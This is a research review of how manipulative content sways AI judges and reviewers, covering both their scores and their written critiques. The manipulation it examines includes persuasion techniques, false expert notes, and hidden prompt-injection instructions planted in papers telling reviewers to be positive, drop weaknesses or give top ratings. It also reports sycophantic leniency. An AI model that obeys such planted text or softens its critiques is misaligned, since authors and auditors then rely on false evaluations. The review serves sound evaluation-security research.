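# How manipulative content damages an AI judge's reasoning as well as its verdict

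## What an AI judge writes, and how its reasoning can fail when its verdict does not

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates a piece of work, such as an exam answer, a scientific paper, a computer program or the output of another model. Researchers also call it a grader or an LLM-as-a-judge. Companies and research groups use AI judges because models now produce far more text than people can read and grade. The judge gives a verdict, which can be a score, a label such as pass or fail, or a choice between candidates. Many judges also write a critique describing what is right and wrong in the work.

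Manipulative content is text in or around the work being judged that pushes the judge towards a verdict but has no bearing on the work's quality. Many experiments show that such text can change verdicts. Far fewer test how it affects the judge's critiques, which can get much worse even when the verdict stays the same.

### What goes in and what comes out

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, a survey of attacks on and through AI judges, write the evaluation as a function:

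*R* = *P*(*X*, *C*)

*P* is the judge model, *X* is the work, and *R* is the result. *C* is the context, which is everything else in the prompt: the task, the grading criteria (the rubric), and sometimes examples of graded work. If *X* holds one piece of work, the judge assesses it on its own. It compares two pieces and ranks three or more. The survey's definition allows *R* to include a written rationale, but the survey then formalises only scores, rankings and selections as output types.

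Whether a judge writes a critique depends largely on its prompt. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, identified six components across nine common judge prompts: a role for the judge, an instruction to score or compare, an instruction to work out its own answer first, the criteria, a request for an explanation, and an output format. By their coding, only two of the nine prompts, Arena-Hard and Google Vertex, ask for an explanation, and only Arena-Hard makes the judge produce its own answer first. Some set-ups also give the judge a reference answer, a solution known to be good, to check the work against. Others give it tools to run the code or query the database it is grading.

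### Who reads the critique

Some AI judges write no reasoning, so manipulative content can affect only their scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model (the policy) to produce responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The older design, the scalar reward model, outputs only a single number for each response. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, as *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) recounts.

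A generative reward model writes text, and software extracts the score from it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, also describes a hybrid that writes a critique and outputs a separate number. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that writing first makes the judge work out what matters in the example at hand, such as whether a program's logic counts for more than its comments. It also points out that training typically checks only whether the final preference label is correct. A false critique that ends in the right label therefore receives the same reward as a true one.

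People read critiques to check the judge. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), for example, requires the judge to cite passages from the response and add a rationale of one or two sentences, so that its decisions can be audited. Other models read critiques to act on them. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model reviews a scientific paper and is then told to rewrite it to address the weaknesses listed in the review. Training loops mostly use a critique indirectly, through the score that comes with it. Auditing and rewriting both depend on the critique being true, but in a pipeline that keeps only the score, false critiques can go unnoticed for a long time.

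### Three routes for manipulative content

The first route is persuasion inside the work, where the author adds appeals or confident framing to an answer without improving it. This can be crude, like flattering the grader, or it can look like the way academics ordinarily promote their work.

Cues attached to the work are labels or stylistic signals irrelevant to its quality, such as a note that an expert wrote it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave tool-using judges a false one-sentence note saying an expert had reviewed the case and reached the opposite conclusion. Across four judges and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the same judge had got right without it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) varies cues of length and confidence while keeping the underlying texts the same.

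Finally, the work may contain hidden instructions addressed to the judge as if they came from whoever runs the evaluation. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Li, Xu and colleagues describe the usual attacker as an authorised submitter, who might plant text in an exam answer, a comment in source code or an entry to a model leaderboard. The attacker controls only that submission, not the judge's prompt or the competing entries. Digital signatures and encryption do not help, since the text does come from the person who submitted it. Al Masoud and colleagues summarise an experiment by Maloyan and Namiot in which injections succeeded 50–68% of the time on average against open models and 27–44% against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both now old.

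These routes overlap. A claim of expert approval can appear in the work or in the judge's instructions, and Brown and colleagues found that their note shifted verdicts roughly half as much when they inserted it into the record of the work as when they put it in the instructions. They used the note to test for confirmation bias and say that it is not an attack, so their 40% is poor evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The survey also covers poisoned training data and doctored rubrics, which fall outside all three routes because they corrupt the judge or its instructions and leave the work unchanged.

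### What most studies have measured

Al Masoud and colleagues screened 863 works for their survey and selected 45. Their summary of attacks covers nine studies, eight of them aimed at a judge, and records how each measured success. The measures include attack success rate, score inflation, false positive rate and the share of unsafe content that the judge flags. None of the studies scores the critique. The survey could have missed work on explanations, because its search terms were security, privacy, toxicity and reliability. But *Faithful or Fabricated?* also says that research on judge bias has concentrated on outcomes and left explanations underexplored.

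In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), Hwang, Lee and colleagues show what a study of verdicts alone can and cannot establish. They chose mathematics because a solution's correctness does not depend on how its author talks about it. They took up to 100 questions from each of six benchmarks, including all 40 from AMC, a set of competition problems. GPT-4o wrote solutions with deliberate errors of calculation, logic or notation, and people checked that the reasoning in each could be followed. Fourteen AI judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasion. The seven persuasion techniques were flattery and appeals to consistency with the judge's past verdicts, majority opinion, authority, reciprocity, pity and the judge's own identity.

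The main results cover four judges on six benchmarks, or 24 combinations for each technique.

| Technique | Combinations in which the average score rose (of 24) | Average rise in those combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | 23 | 2.34% |
| Consistency | 22 | 3.55% |
| Identity | 20 | 2.33% |
| Authority | 18 | 2.49% |
| Flattery | 16 | 1.21% |
| Majority | 11 | 1.41% |
| Pity | 7 | 0.89% |

The right-hand column leaves out every case in which the score fell, which makes the techniques look stronger than they were. GPT-4o, for example, gave lower scores on all six benchmarks to solutions that appealed to majority opinion, with drops of between 2.6% and 6.5%. The largest rise among the four judges was 8%, when an appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average on the AMC problems from 3.88 to 4.19. Scores from some of the other ten judges changed far more. The smallest, a Llama model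 with one billion parameters, raised its average on AMC by 53% when the solutions claimed expert approval.

Hwang and colleagues also had one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compare pairs of flawed solutions to 100 questions. Adding an appeal to consistency to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The rival's share fell only from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from ties. That looks more like a bias in close cases than a collapse of judgement. Combining two techniques worked better than using one, with rises of up to 10.6% for the same judge.

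Even before any persuasion was added, the four judges in the main results gave these deliberately wrong solutions average scores between 2.6 and 4.4 out of 5, so they were already missing errors or forgiving them. The study doesn't show which, because its grading prompt required a number and forbade any explanation. The closest evidence comes from a side experiment in which Qwen 2.5 14B reasoned in writing before scoring. Score inflation tended to grow, and Hwang and colleagues remark that the persuasive language often appeared in the judge's justification. They offer this as an observation, and the result they report is again the change in score.

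Wording can still change newer judges' verdicts, and researchers still mostly measure the verdict rather than the reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues rewrote 120 conference submissions in ways meant to preserve the scientific content, then had five AI reviewers rate them. Stronger framing of the evidence raised the overall rating by up to 0.93 points on a ten-point scale, but not every rewrite raised ratings. Claude Sonnet 5's average rating fell by 0.14 when GPT-5.5 strengthened a paper's rhetoric in all six ways the researchers had defined, and rose by 0.19 when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting. The reviewers also produced structured reviews, but the researchers analysed only the ratings.

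*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested nine frontier models with scripted objections raised in conversation after the verdict, a different kind of pressure from text in the work being judged. The models changed their verdicts 25–71% of the time. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary grading, because the researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be unsure.

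A judge may give a flawed solution a higher score because it missed the error, or because it found the error and let it pass. In the terms of *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), discriminability (how well the judge tells correct work from incorrect) may have dropped, or the decision criterion (how much evidence of correctness it demands) may have shifted. These are very different failures for someone who relies on the critique, and a single score is not enough to distinguish them.

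### Four combinations of reasoning and verdict

A critique is sound here if it names the flaws that matter and what it says about the work is true. It is damaged if it misses those flaws, invents others or relies on irrelevant features. This standard applies to the written text, not to whether the text reflects the computation that produced the verdict. Either kind of critique can accompany a right or a wrong verdict, and the consequences for someone using the critique differ in each case.

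| Critique | Verdict | Cost to someone who uses the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | Only the time it takes to read. |
| Sound | Wrong | The verdict misleads, but the evidence against it is on the page. A careful reader can overrule the judge; software that keeps only the verdict cannot. |
| Damaged | Right | Nothing looks amiss. An author repairs the wrong things, and an auditor trusts bad reasons because the decision was good. |
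| Damaged | Wrong | The critique lends support to the error. A test against known answers will at least expose the verdict. |

Brown and colleagues found many cases in which a judge investigated soundly but gave the wrong verdict. In one, a judge had to decide whether an AI agent had moved a database correctly. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, then deferred to the false expert note and failed the agent. A second model compared each judge's runs with and without the note, and classified 67–75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as this kind of failure. In the remaining reversals, which belong in the bottom row of the table, the judge either invented support for the note or stopped looking as soon as something seemed to confirm it.

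An AI judge can reach the right verdict through bad reasoning even when nothing has manipulated it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared the reasons AI judges give with those of human experts. They split each expert's explanation into separate points, had the judge list five reasons for its choice, and used another model to match the two lists one to one. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the expert's points that the judge recovered, averaged over cases. In one case, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters, and OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response the expert preferred. The expert gave four reasons, including that the losing response broke the length limit and left out the product's name. o3 recovered three of these reasons and o3-mini recovered none. Instead, o3-mini credited the winner for its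 emoji and, without counting the characters, for a heading that said it met the limit.

The best of 19 models reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. This score can understate how many of a judge's reasons were sound, because experts gave up to seven points while the judge had only five slots, and a judge gets no credit for spotting a real defect that the expert left out. The comparison between models is more informative, since o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 at similar accuracy.

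Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasoning worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge only for correct choices, its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%, and the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. A judge that they also rewarded for matching the experts' reasons reached 37% consistency. The two judges picked the right response about equally often during training.

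Wang and colleagues' measure is close to flaw recall, the share of a work's flaws named in the critique. Computing it requires a list of the flaws, so some researchers plant errors in the work.

An invented example shows how far flaw recall can fall without changing the verdict. Suppose a model writes a short report on waiting times at a clinic, with four serious errors. It divides by the wrong total, leaves out patients who gave up and went home, swaps the figures for two months, and treats a correlation as a cause. The rubric tells the judge to fail any report with a serious error. The judge names the first three errors and fails the report. The model then adds a manipulative passage and changes nothing else. This time the judge names only the swapped figures, and again fails the report.

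| | Original report | Report with manipulative content |
|---|---|---|
| Errors present | 4 | 4 |
| Errors the critique names | 3 | 1 |
| Flaw recall | 75% | 25% |
| Verdict | Fail (right) | Fail (right) |

A study that recorded only verdicts would score the judge as correct both times and find no effect from the manipulation. A hundred such reports would give the same result, because under this rubric one named error is enough for a correct fail. An author who corrects exactly the errors listed would leave one error in the report after the first critique and three after the second. If the author fixes the swapped months and resubmits with the manipulative passage still in place, the judge may find nothing else to object to and give its first wrong verdict, passing a report with three serious errors.

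## Whether the critique names fewer flaws

Most of the evidence on manipulated critiques comes from the peer review of scientific papers. An AI reviewer, meaning an AI judge that reviews papers, usually lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses and gives a rating, so researchers can count the weaknesses before and after they tamper with the paper. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, recount reports that authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in real manuscripts, and the machine-learning conference ICLR now treats this as research misconduct.

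The number of weaknesses a critique names only roughly measures flaw recall, because nobody has a full list of a real paper's flaws.

### What AI reviewers miss before anyone manipulates them

Manipulation can only remove flaws that the reviewer would otherwise have named. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada et al., 2026) measured which flaws a reviewer names without manipulation by planting contradictions in 257 papers from five AI conferences. A language model first mapped each paper as a graph linking its main claims to the lesser claims, evidence and methods around them. The researchers then picked points at different distances from a main claim and replaced the passage at each point with one that contradicted the paper. This produced 1,164 altered papers, each with one known error.

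The researchers tested four review systems. They counted an error as found if at least one of a system's reviews identified it, as judged by OpenAI's o3 model. Their own system, Multi-Layered Review, generated four reviews per paper. It found more than 70% of the contradictions in main claims, about four times the rate of the next best system. All four systems did worse on errors further from the main claims. Part of Multi-Layered Review's lead came from its underlying Claude model, since one rival system improved considerably when the researchers switched it to the same model. They credit the rest to its design, which makes the model read the paper in stages before writing the review.

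The 70% figure probably overstates how well AI reviewers find errors. Human readers judged that 34% of a sample of 50 planted passages did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences, which could give the error away. Teo and colleagues also tested the four systems on papers withdrawn from a preprint server because of genuine errors, and compared each review with the retraction notice.

| Review system | Named the same error | Named the same or a similar problem |
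|---|---|---|
| Multi-Layered Review | 16% | 26% |
| AI Reviewer | 9% | 14% |
| AgentReview | 6% | 18% |
| LLM-Review | 2% | 5% |

Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, but the systems were built for machine-learning papers, so the rates may be lower than they would be in machine learning.

Faulty reasoning seems to be hard for AI reviewers too. Li, Wang and colleagues describe a test in which Nils Dycke and Iryna Gurevych broke the links between a paper's results, its interpretation of them and its claims. As a control, they also made edits that preserved the meaning, since any change to a paper may change its review. Dycke and Gurevych state the outcome in their title, *Automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning in research papers*.

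In Li, Xiong and colleagues' comparison of 12 AI reviewers, all wrote longer reviews than people did, averaging 194 to 516 words compared with 155. But many of the weaknesses they listed may be of little use. The researchers cite Ye and colleagues' finding that AI reviewers are 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that a paper's authors have already disclosed. When researchers tried Multi-Layered Review on their own manuscripts, they agreed with 56 of the 82 weaknesses they responded to. Some of the other 26 were presumably wrong, although authors are not neutral about criticism of their own work.

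This makes the studies below harder to interpret. If a manipulated review lists two fewer weaknesses, the reviewer may have dropped two real flaws, two mistaken objections or two points copied from the paper's own limitations section. And if a system finds only 2–16% of real errors without manipulation, manipulation could eliminate all of those detections while barely shortening the average review.

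### Small edits that leave the meaning alone

*Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted negative comments as well as scores. It used 523 ICLR submissions from 2020–2023 and four models that are now old. In one task, the model scored a paper on eight aspects, such as originality and clarity. In another, it wrote a review and labelled each sentence with the aspect it addressed and whether it was positive or negative. The researchers then made small changes to the papers' characters, words or style, intending to keep the meaning intact. For each paper, they searched for the version that raised the total score most.

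They tried five kinds of edit. The table gives the range of average changes across the five.

| Reviewer | Total score, summed over eight aspects | Positive labels per review | Negative labels per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +3.44 to +3.77 | +0.24 to +0.36 | −0.69 to −0.84 |
| GPT-4o | +4.05 to +4.73 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −1.12 to −1.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +2.36 to +2.98 | −0.06 to −0.16 | −1.51 to −2.25 |
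| Mistral Small 3.1 | +3.55 to +4.17 | −0.01 to −0.04 | −0.19 to −0.47 |

Every model made fewer negative comments after every kind of edit. Praise increased to fill the gap only in GPT-4o-mini's reviews. The size of the drop in criticism had little relation to the change in score. Mistral's scores rose more than Llama's, yet its reviews lost far less criticism. Lin and colleagues write that the loss was particularly evident in both models, but their numbers support this only for Llama.

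The way the researchers chose the edits inflates the score increases. The search queried the model between 25 and 69 times per paper on average, and with that many attempts some version is likely to score higher by luck. The drop in negative comments is less open to this objection, because the search selected for higher scores, not milder reviews. Still, the researchers compared the winning version with the clean paper, not with a randomly chosen edit, so almost any change to the text might have reduced the criticism. The model reviewers also labelled their own sentences, so the count of negative comments would fall if a model raised the same objection but stopped labelling it as negative.

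### Hidden instructions to the reviewer

Two studies by largely the same team tested planted instructions but measured the review text in different ways. In the earlier study, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 submissions to ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. The model reviewed each paper with and without a hidden instruction to be positive and leave out the negatives. The instruction raised the average rating from 6.86 to 7.21 on a ten-point scale.

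Yet GPT-5-mini went on listing weaknesses, and they were about the same kinds of thing as before. The team condensed each strength and weakness to a short label, grouped the labels into 80 clusters, and sorted the clusters into eight themes such as novelty, experimental rigour and clarity. They then compared how two sets of reviews spread their comments over the themes, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

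JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

*P* and *Q* are the two sets of shares, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The result is zero when the shares are identical. For weaknesses, the divergence was 0.001 between clean and manipulated reviews and 0.043 between GPT-5-mini's clean reviews and human reviews.

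This is evidence that a hidden instruction does not simply empty a review of criticism. But it does not show that the reviews named as many flaws, because the measure compares proportions. If a clean review lists four weaknesses in the experiments, two in the theory and two in the writing, and the manipulated review lists two, one and one, the divergence is zero even though the manipulated review lists half as many weaknesses.

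Hidden text that targeted the list of weaknesses itself had a very different effect. GPT-5-mini then listed only one weakness in 30% of reviews, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so in up to 81%. A separate instruction aimed at the rating led GPT-5-mini to give a perfect 10 in 30% of cases, a score it never gave without manipulation or under the general instruction. An attacker can evidently target the critique directly, and a model that mostly ignores a general instruction may still follow a specific one.

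Li, Xiong and colleagues did count weaknesses in their 2026 study. They ran 12 models on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, again with and without a general hidden instruction. They analysed only papers that the model had rated below 8 without the instruction, and recorded the share whose rating rose and the share whose review listed fewer weaknesses. Results for five of the 12 models are shown below, with the conferences in the same order.

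| Reviewer | Rating rose | Fewer weaknesses listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96%, 92%, 26% | 36%, 21%, 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77%, 76%, 75% | 50%, 33%, 42% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22%, 8%, 9% | 35%, 33%, 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13%, 8%, 7% | 30%, 33%, 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10%, 13%, 9% | 38%, 41%, 40% |

Li, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the instruction can soften written criticism even when it leaves the rating unchanged, citing Claude Haiku 4.5 as an example. If they are right, the finding is important because anyone monitoring only the ratings would think the model was nearly immune.

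The study does not rule out chance as an explanation, since two reviews of the same paper will often list different numbers of weaknesses. If the two counts match with probability *t*, and neither review tends to list more, the second will list fewer with probability (1 − *t*)/2. For a reviewer that lists four, five or six weaknesses equally often and independently each time, *t* is one third, so the second review will list fewer 33% of the time even without manipulation. Most of the figures in the right-hand column are close to 33%. The researchers set the models to their least random mode, which should make repeated runs on an identical paper agree more often. But the manipulated paper differs from the clean one, and a small change in the input can alter a long review in many places.

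Other results from the study also suggest that chance explains much of why some reviews listed fewer weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini's rating rose for 92% of the ICLR 2023 papers and only 26% of the ICLR 2025 papers, but the share of its reviews with fewer weaknesses was almost the same, at 21% and 22%. The researchers also tested Gemini 3 Flash with a dozen versions of the hidden text that differed in wording, placement and repetition. The share of papers with a higher rating ranged from 37% to 100%, while the share with fewer weaknesses stayed between 23% and 37%. The version that raised every rating reduced the number of weaknesses in only 28% of cases. If the hidden text were the main reason reviews listed fewer weaknesses, the share with fewer weaknesses should have varied more.

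Some real loss of criticism seems likely for Gemini 2.5 Flash at NeurIPS, because the share expected from chance alone, (1 − *t*)/2, would reach the observed 50% only if the two counts never matched. Estimating that loss would require the share of reviews that listed more weaknesses after the manipulation, but the study's measure counts only decreases. The paper's figures for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are also inconsistent. The main table puts the share that listed fewer weaknesses at 31–50%, depending on the conference, but an appendix gives 17% overall.

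Together, the two studies leave little doubt that a targeted instruction can shorten the list of weaknesses. The evidence that a general instruction does so is weaker than it appears from the percentages.

### The text and the rating can move separately

Teo and colleagues added hidden text to 50 rejected papers and recorded each review system's rating before and after. They also had GPT-4.1 predict each review's score from its written parts alone. On human reviews, GPT-4.1's predictions had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.78 with the reviewers' actual scores, so they are a fair measure of how favourable a review sounds.

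| Review system | Score predicted from the text | System's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Review | 6.88 → 9.30 | none given |
| AgentReview | 5.51 → 7.19 | 5.68 → 6.11 |
| AI Reviewer | 7.16 → 7.88 | 6.68 → 8.00 |
| Multi-Layered Review | 7.30 → 8.00 | 6.44 → 6.70 |

On average, the review text became more favourable in all four systems. But AgentReview's text changed four times as much as its rating, while AI Reviewer's rating changed nearly twice as much as its text. AgentReview's small change in rating may be weak evidence of robustness, because its ratings generally fall between 4 and 6 regardless of the paper.

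Teo and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI Reviewer's text held up better than its rating. A meta-reviewer, a model that merges several reviews into one, never received the planted instruction. The review template also has a separate limitations section, which the hidden text did not target. If the second reason is right, some parts of a critique may stay informative after others have been corrupted, and readers would do well to check the sections the attack did not target. However, the researchers did not test this explanation by removing the limitations section or comparing the sections one by one.

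Multi-Layered Review's small average change in predicted score, 0.70, is misleading because it combines papers that the system penalised for cheating with papers that it overpraised. The standard deviation of the change was 2.46, more than three times the average. The system detected the hidden text in 8 of the 50 cases and treated most of these as severe ethical violations. Teo and colleagues found that the injected text generally had a strong influence on all four systems.

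A score predicted from a review's text reflects tone as much as content, so it could rise if the reviewer kept every objection but phrased each one more gently. Teo and colleagues could have checked for this with their planted contradictions, but they used them only in papers without hidden instructions.

### Changing the rhetoric and keeping the science

Hidden instructions are clearly cheating, but rhetoric is harder to police because every author chooses how confidently to present a result. Li, Wang and colleagues' rewriting experiment covers 4,200 manuscripts, including the 120 originals. Most of the rewrites changed one of six features, such as how assertively the paper claims novelty or how much it emphasises favourable comparisons. The researchers varied each feature in both directions to separate the effect of a particular style from the effect of rewriting itself. They instructed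 the rewriting models to preserve the methods, reported values and findings, but automatic checks covered only structural elements such as citations, labels and code.

The researchers analysed the overall rating, the sub-scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, and the reviewer's stated confidence, but not the written weaknesses. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on whether rhetoric changes which flaws a reviewer names.

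Greater emphasis on the evidence raised the overall rating by 0.29 points on average, and less emphasis lowered it by 0.30. Bolder claims of novelty raised the rating by 0.19, while more cautious ones lowered it by 0.35. An author who hedges appropriately may therefore lose more than a boastful one gains.

The sub-scores are the closest evidence of what the critiques say. Changes in the overall rating mostly tracked changes in the scores for contribution and soundness, and only weakly tracked changes in presentation. For Qwen 3.5 Flash under the standard instructions, the correlation was about 0.74 with contribution and 0.28 with presentation. The reviewers apparently treated a difference in style as a difference in scientific merit. The written weaknesses probably shift in the same way, with a cautiously written paper drawing more complaints about its contribution, but that is a guess until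 someone reads the reviews.

A stricter prompt told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The prompt lowered ratings by 1.36 points on average but did not consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric.

In the arm where a model used the written weaknesses from its own review to revise an already rewritten paper, the resulting papers scored 0.04 points lower on average than papers rewritten a second time without a review. The critiques may have contained little of use, but this result is weak evidence of that because the rewriter could change only the wording and could not add a missing experiment.

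The experiment also casts some doubt on the hidden-instruction results. Papers that a reviewer had first rated very low tended to get higher ratings after rewriting. Even rewrites that played down the evidence raised the average rating of papers that had started between 1 and 3. Papers first rated 8 or above tended to get lower ratings. Li, Wang and colleagues note that part of this may be regression to the mean, because an unusually low first rating is partly bad luck and a second rating is likely to be higher. Li, Xiong and colleagues looked only at papers first rated below 8, so they would have found some increases even without the hidden instruction. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the results for a model that raised 96% of its ratings, but it could explain a good part of the increases for models that raised about 10%.

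### Sycophantic feedback as an earlier parallel

Researchers had noticed overly lenient critiques before they studied attacks on AI reviewers. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to accommodate what the user seems to believe or prefer, and in feedback sycophancy the model is too positive about the user's own work. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites an explanation that goes back to Sharma and colleagues, first released in 2023. People, and reward models trained on their choices, give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user, so training on those ratings rewards agreement even when the user is wrong.

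That history gives a reason to expect AI judges to go easy on work whose author seems pleased with it. Recent results on factual sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else, offer less clear support. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. But Opus 5 also followed a source described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5, even though the suggested answer was correct in half of the questions. A model that resists persuasion may therefore also resist legitimate correction.

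The researchers also told models in some cases that the user would see the answer, and in others that only a private grader would. The user's false belief had a similar effect in both cases. This suggests the models were treating the belief as evidence more than trying to please someone. If AI reviewers behave the same way, an author's confident claims could sway them even though someone else asked for the review.

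However, it is doubtful that these results carry over to critiques. Shapira and colleagues disabled 1,000 internal weights linked to factual sycophancy in each of two small, older models. The models became less deferential about facts in many settings, but the researchers found no consistent evidence that feedback sycophancy relies on the same mechanism. A model that doesn't defer on a factual question might still write a flattering review, so developers need to test for the two separately.

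### What a shorter list of weaknesses can mean

Suppose an AI reviewer reads a drug trial and lists three weaknesses: the control group was older than the treatment group, the sample was small, and the abstract overstates the benefit. After someone adds manipulative content, the reviewer lists only the small sample. It could have left out the other two for at least three different reasons.

The reviewer may have missed the flaws. In that case the review won't mention them, and someone else would have to read the work again to find them.

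A judge that names fewer flaws may have softened some of them instead of omitting them. The age difference might now appear as a suggestion for future work, or in a sentence that the reviewer labels as neutral. A count of negative comments would miss the flaw, although a careful reader could still find it. Lin and colleagues' self-labelled sentences are open to this interpretation, and a score predicted from the text cannot show whether a flaw was softened or omitted.

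Or the reviewer may have recognised both flaws and left them out of the final text. This is a natural explanation for the reviews that shrank to a single weakness in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, since the hidden text targeted the length of the list. If so, asking the reviewer directly about the control group might bring the criticism back. But the reviewer may instead have stopped looking once it found one weakness to report, which would produce the same review.

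These possibilities need different remedies, but the peer-review experiments do not distinguish between them. None of the manipulation studies described here put a known error into the manipulated papers, so they can show that a review contains less criticism but not that the reviewer overlooked a particular flaw.

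## Whether the judge stops seeing flaws or lowers its bar

A judge that passes flawed work may have missed the flaw or lowered its bar. Signal detection theory, long used to study human perception, can help tell which happened, but it requires verdicts on right answers as well as wrong ones. A judge that has stopped seeing flaws treats right and wrong answers more alike, while one that has lowered its bar accepts more of both.

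The two problems need different remedies. If the judge has lowered its bar, whoever runs the evaluation can try to raise it again with stricter instructions, or correct the results statistically. If the judge no longer sees the flaws, a stricter bar only makes it reject more good work along with the bad. The judge then needs better evidence, such as a reference answer, or someone else has to check the work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) makes a similar distinction for replacing one judge model with another. It recommends recalibrating if only the overall level of the scores has changed, rescoring the work if its ranking has changed, and withholding the new judge if it can't tell good work from bad.

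### Two measures from accept and reject decisions

The calculation starts from two rates. The correct rejection rate (CRR) is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects, and the incorrect rejection rate (IRR) is the share of right answers that it rejects. Discriminability, *d′*, and the decision criterion, *c*, are then:

*d′* = *z*(CRR) − *z*(IRR)

*c* = ½[*z*(CRR) + *z*(IRR)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A judge with a *d′* of zero rejects right and wrong answers equally often. A negative *c* means the judge leans towards accepting answers, and the lower *c* is, the more lenient the judge.

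In this invented example, manipulation cuts the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 50% in two different ways.

| | CRR | IRR | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before manipulation | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| The judge lowers its bar | 50% | 2% | 2 | −1 |
| The judge stops seeing flaws | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A test that used only wrong answers would give the same result for the judges in the last two rows, even though one still separates right answers from wrong ones as well as before and the other does no better than chance.

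### Fixed answers and changing explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* applies these measures to 14 judges that read images. Its benchmark, JUPE, keeps the image, question and proposed answer fixed and varies only the accompanying explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the answers, 84 of them right and 96 wrong. The judges had no reference answer and chose one of four labels, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The researchers counted the two lower labels as rejections.

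GPT-5.4 mini also wrote three kinds of plausible explanation. A plain explanation justifies the answer after the fact. A chain-of-thought explanation is the reasoning the model produced along with the answer. A persuasive explanation rewrites that reasoning using one of 41 techniques, including threats and compliments. As controls, the researchers used generic text that could accompany any answer, and mismatched reasoning taken from another question in the same field.

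| Explanation | CRR | IRR | Change in *c* | Change in *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | – | – |
| Plain | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.04 |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 | +0.09 |
| Persuasive | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 | +0.06 |
| Generic | 45.5% | 25.1% | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Mismatched | 74.5% | 54.0% | +0.95 | +0.05 |

Plausible explanations lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Deliberate persuasion worked no better than a plain justification. Across the 41 techniques, the persuasiveness of the wording did not correlate with the size of the drop, so a filter that looks for flattery or pressure would miss much of the problem.

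The explanations also overturned confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that judges called "definitely incorrect" when shown no explanation, they accepted 36–39% once a plausible one was added. Adding generic text instead flipped only 10%, a rough estimate of how often verdicts flip without a plausible explanation.

Overall accuracy barely changed, falling from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With plain explanations, the average judge rejected about 12 fewer of the 96 wrong answers but accepted about 9 more of the 84 right ones. The net loss was only about three correct verdicts in 180, so an evaluation that tracked accuracy alone would probably have missed that the judge had begun to accept more answers.

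### On average, the bar moved

Putting the average rates into the formulas gives the following for plain explanations.

| | *z*(CRR) | *z*(IRR) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.192 | −0.729 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain explanation | −0.533 | −1.146 | 0.61 | −0.84 |

This calculation averages the 14 judges' rates before applying the formulas. The researchers instead computed *c* and *d′* for each judge and then averaged the changes. The two methods can give different answers because *z* is not linear, but here they nearly agree. By the researchers' method, *c* fell by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.50) and *d′* rose by 0.04 (−0.16 to +0.26). On average, these judges became more lenient but no less able to recognize flaws.

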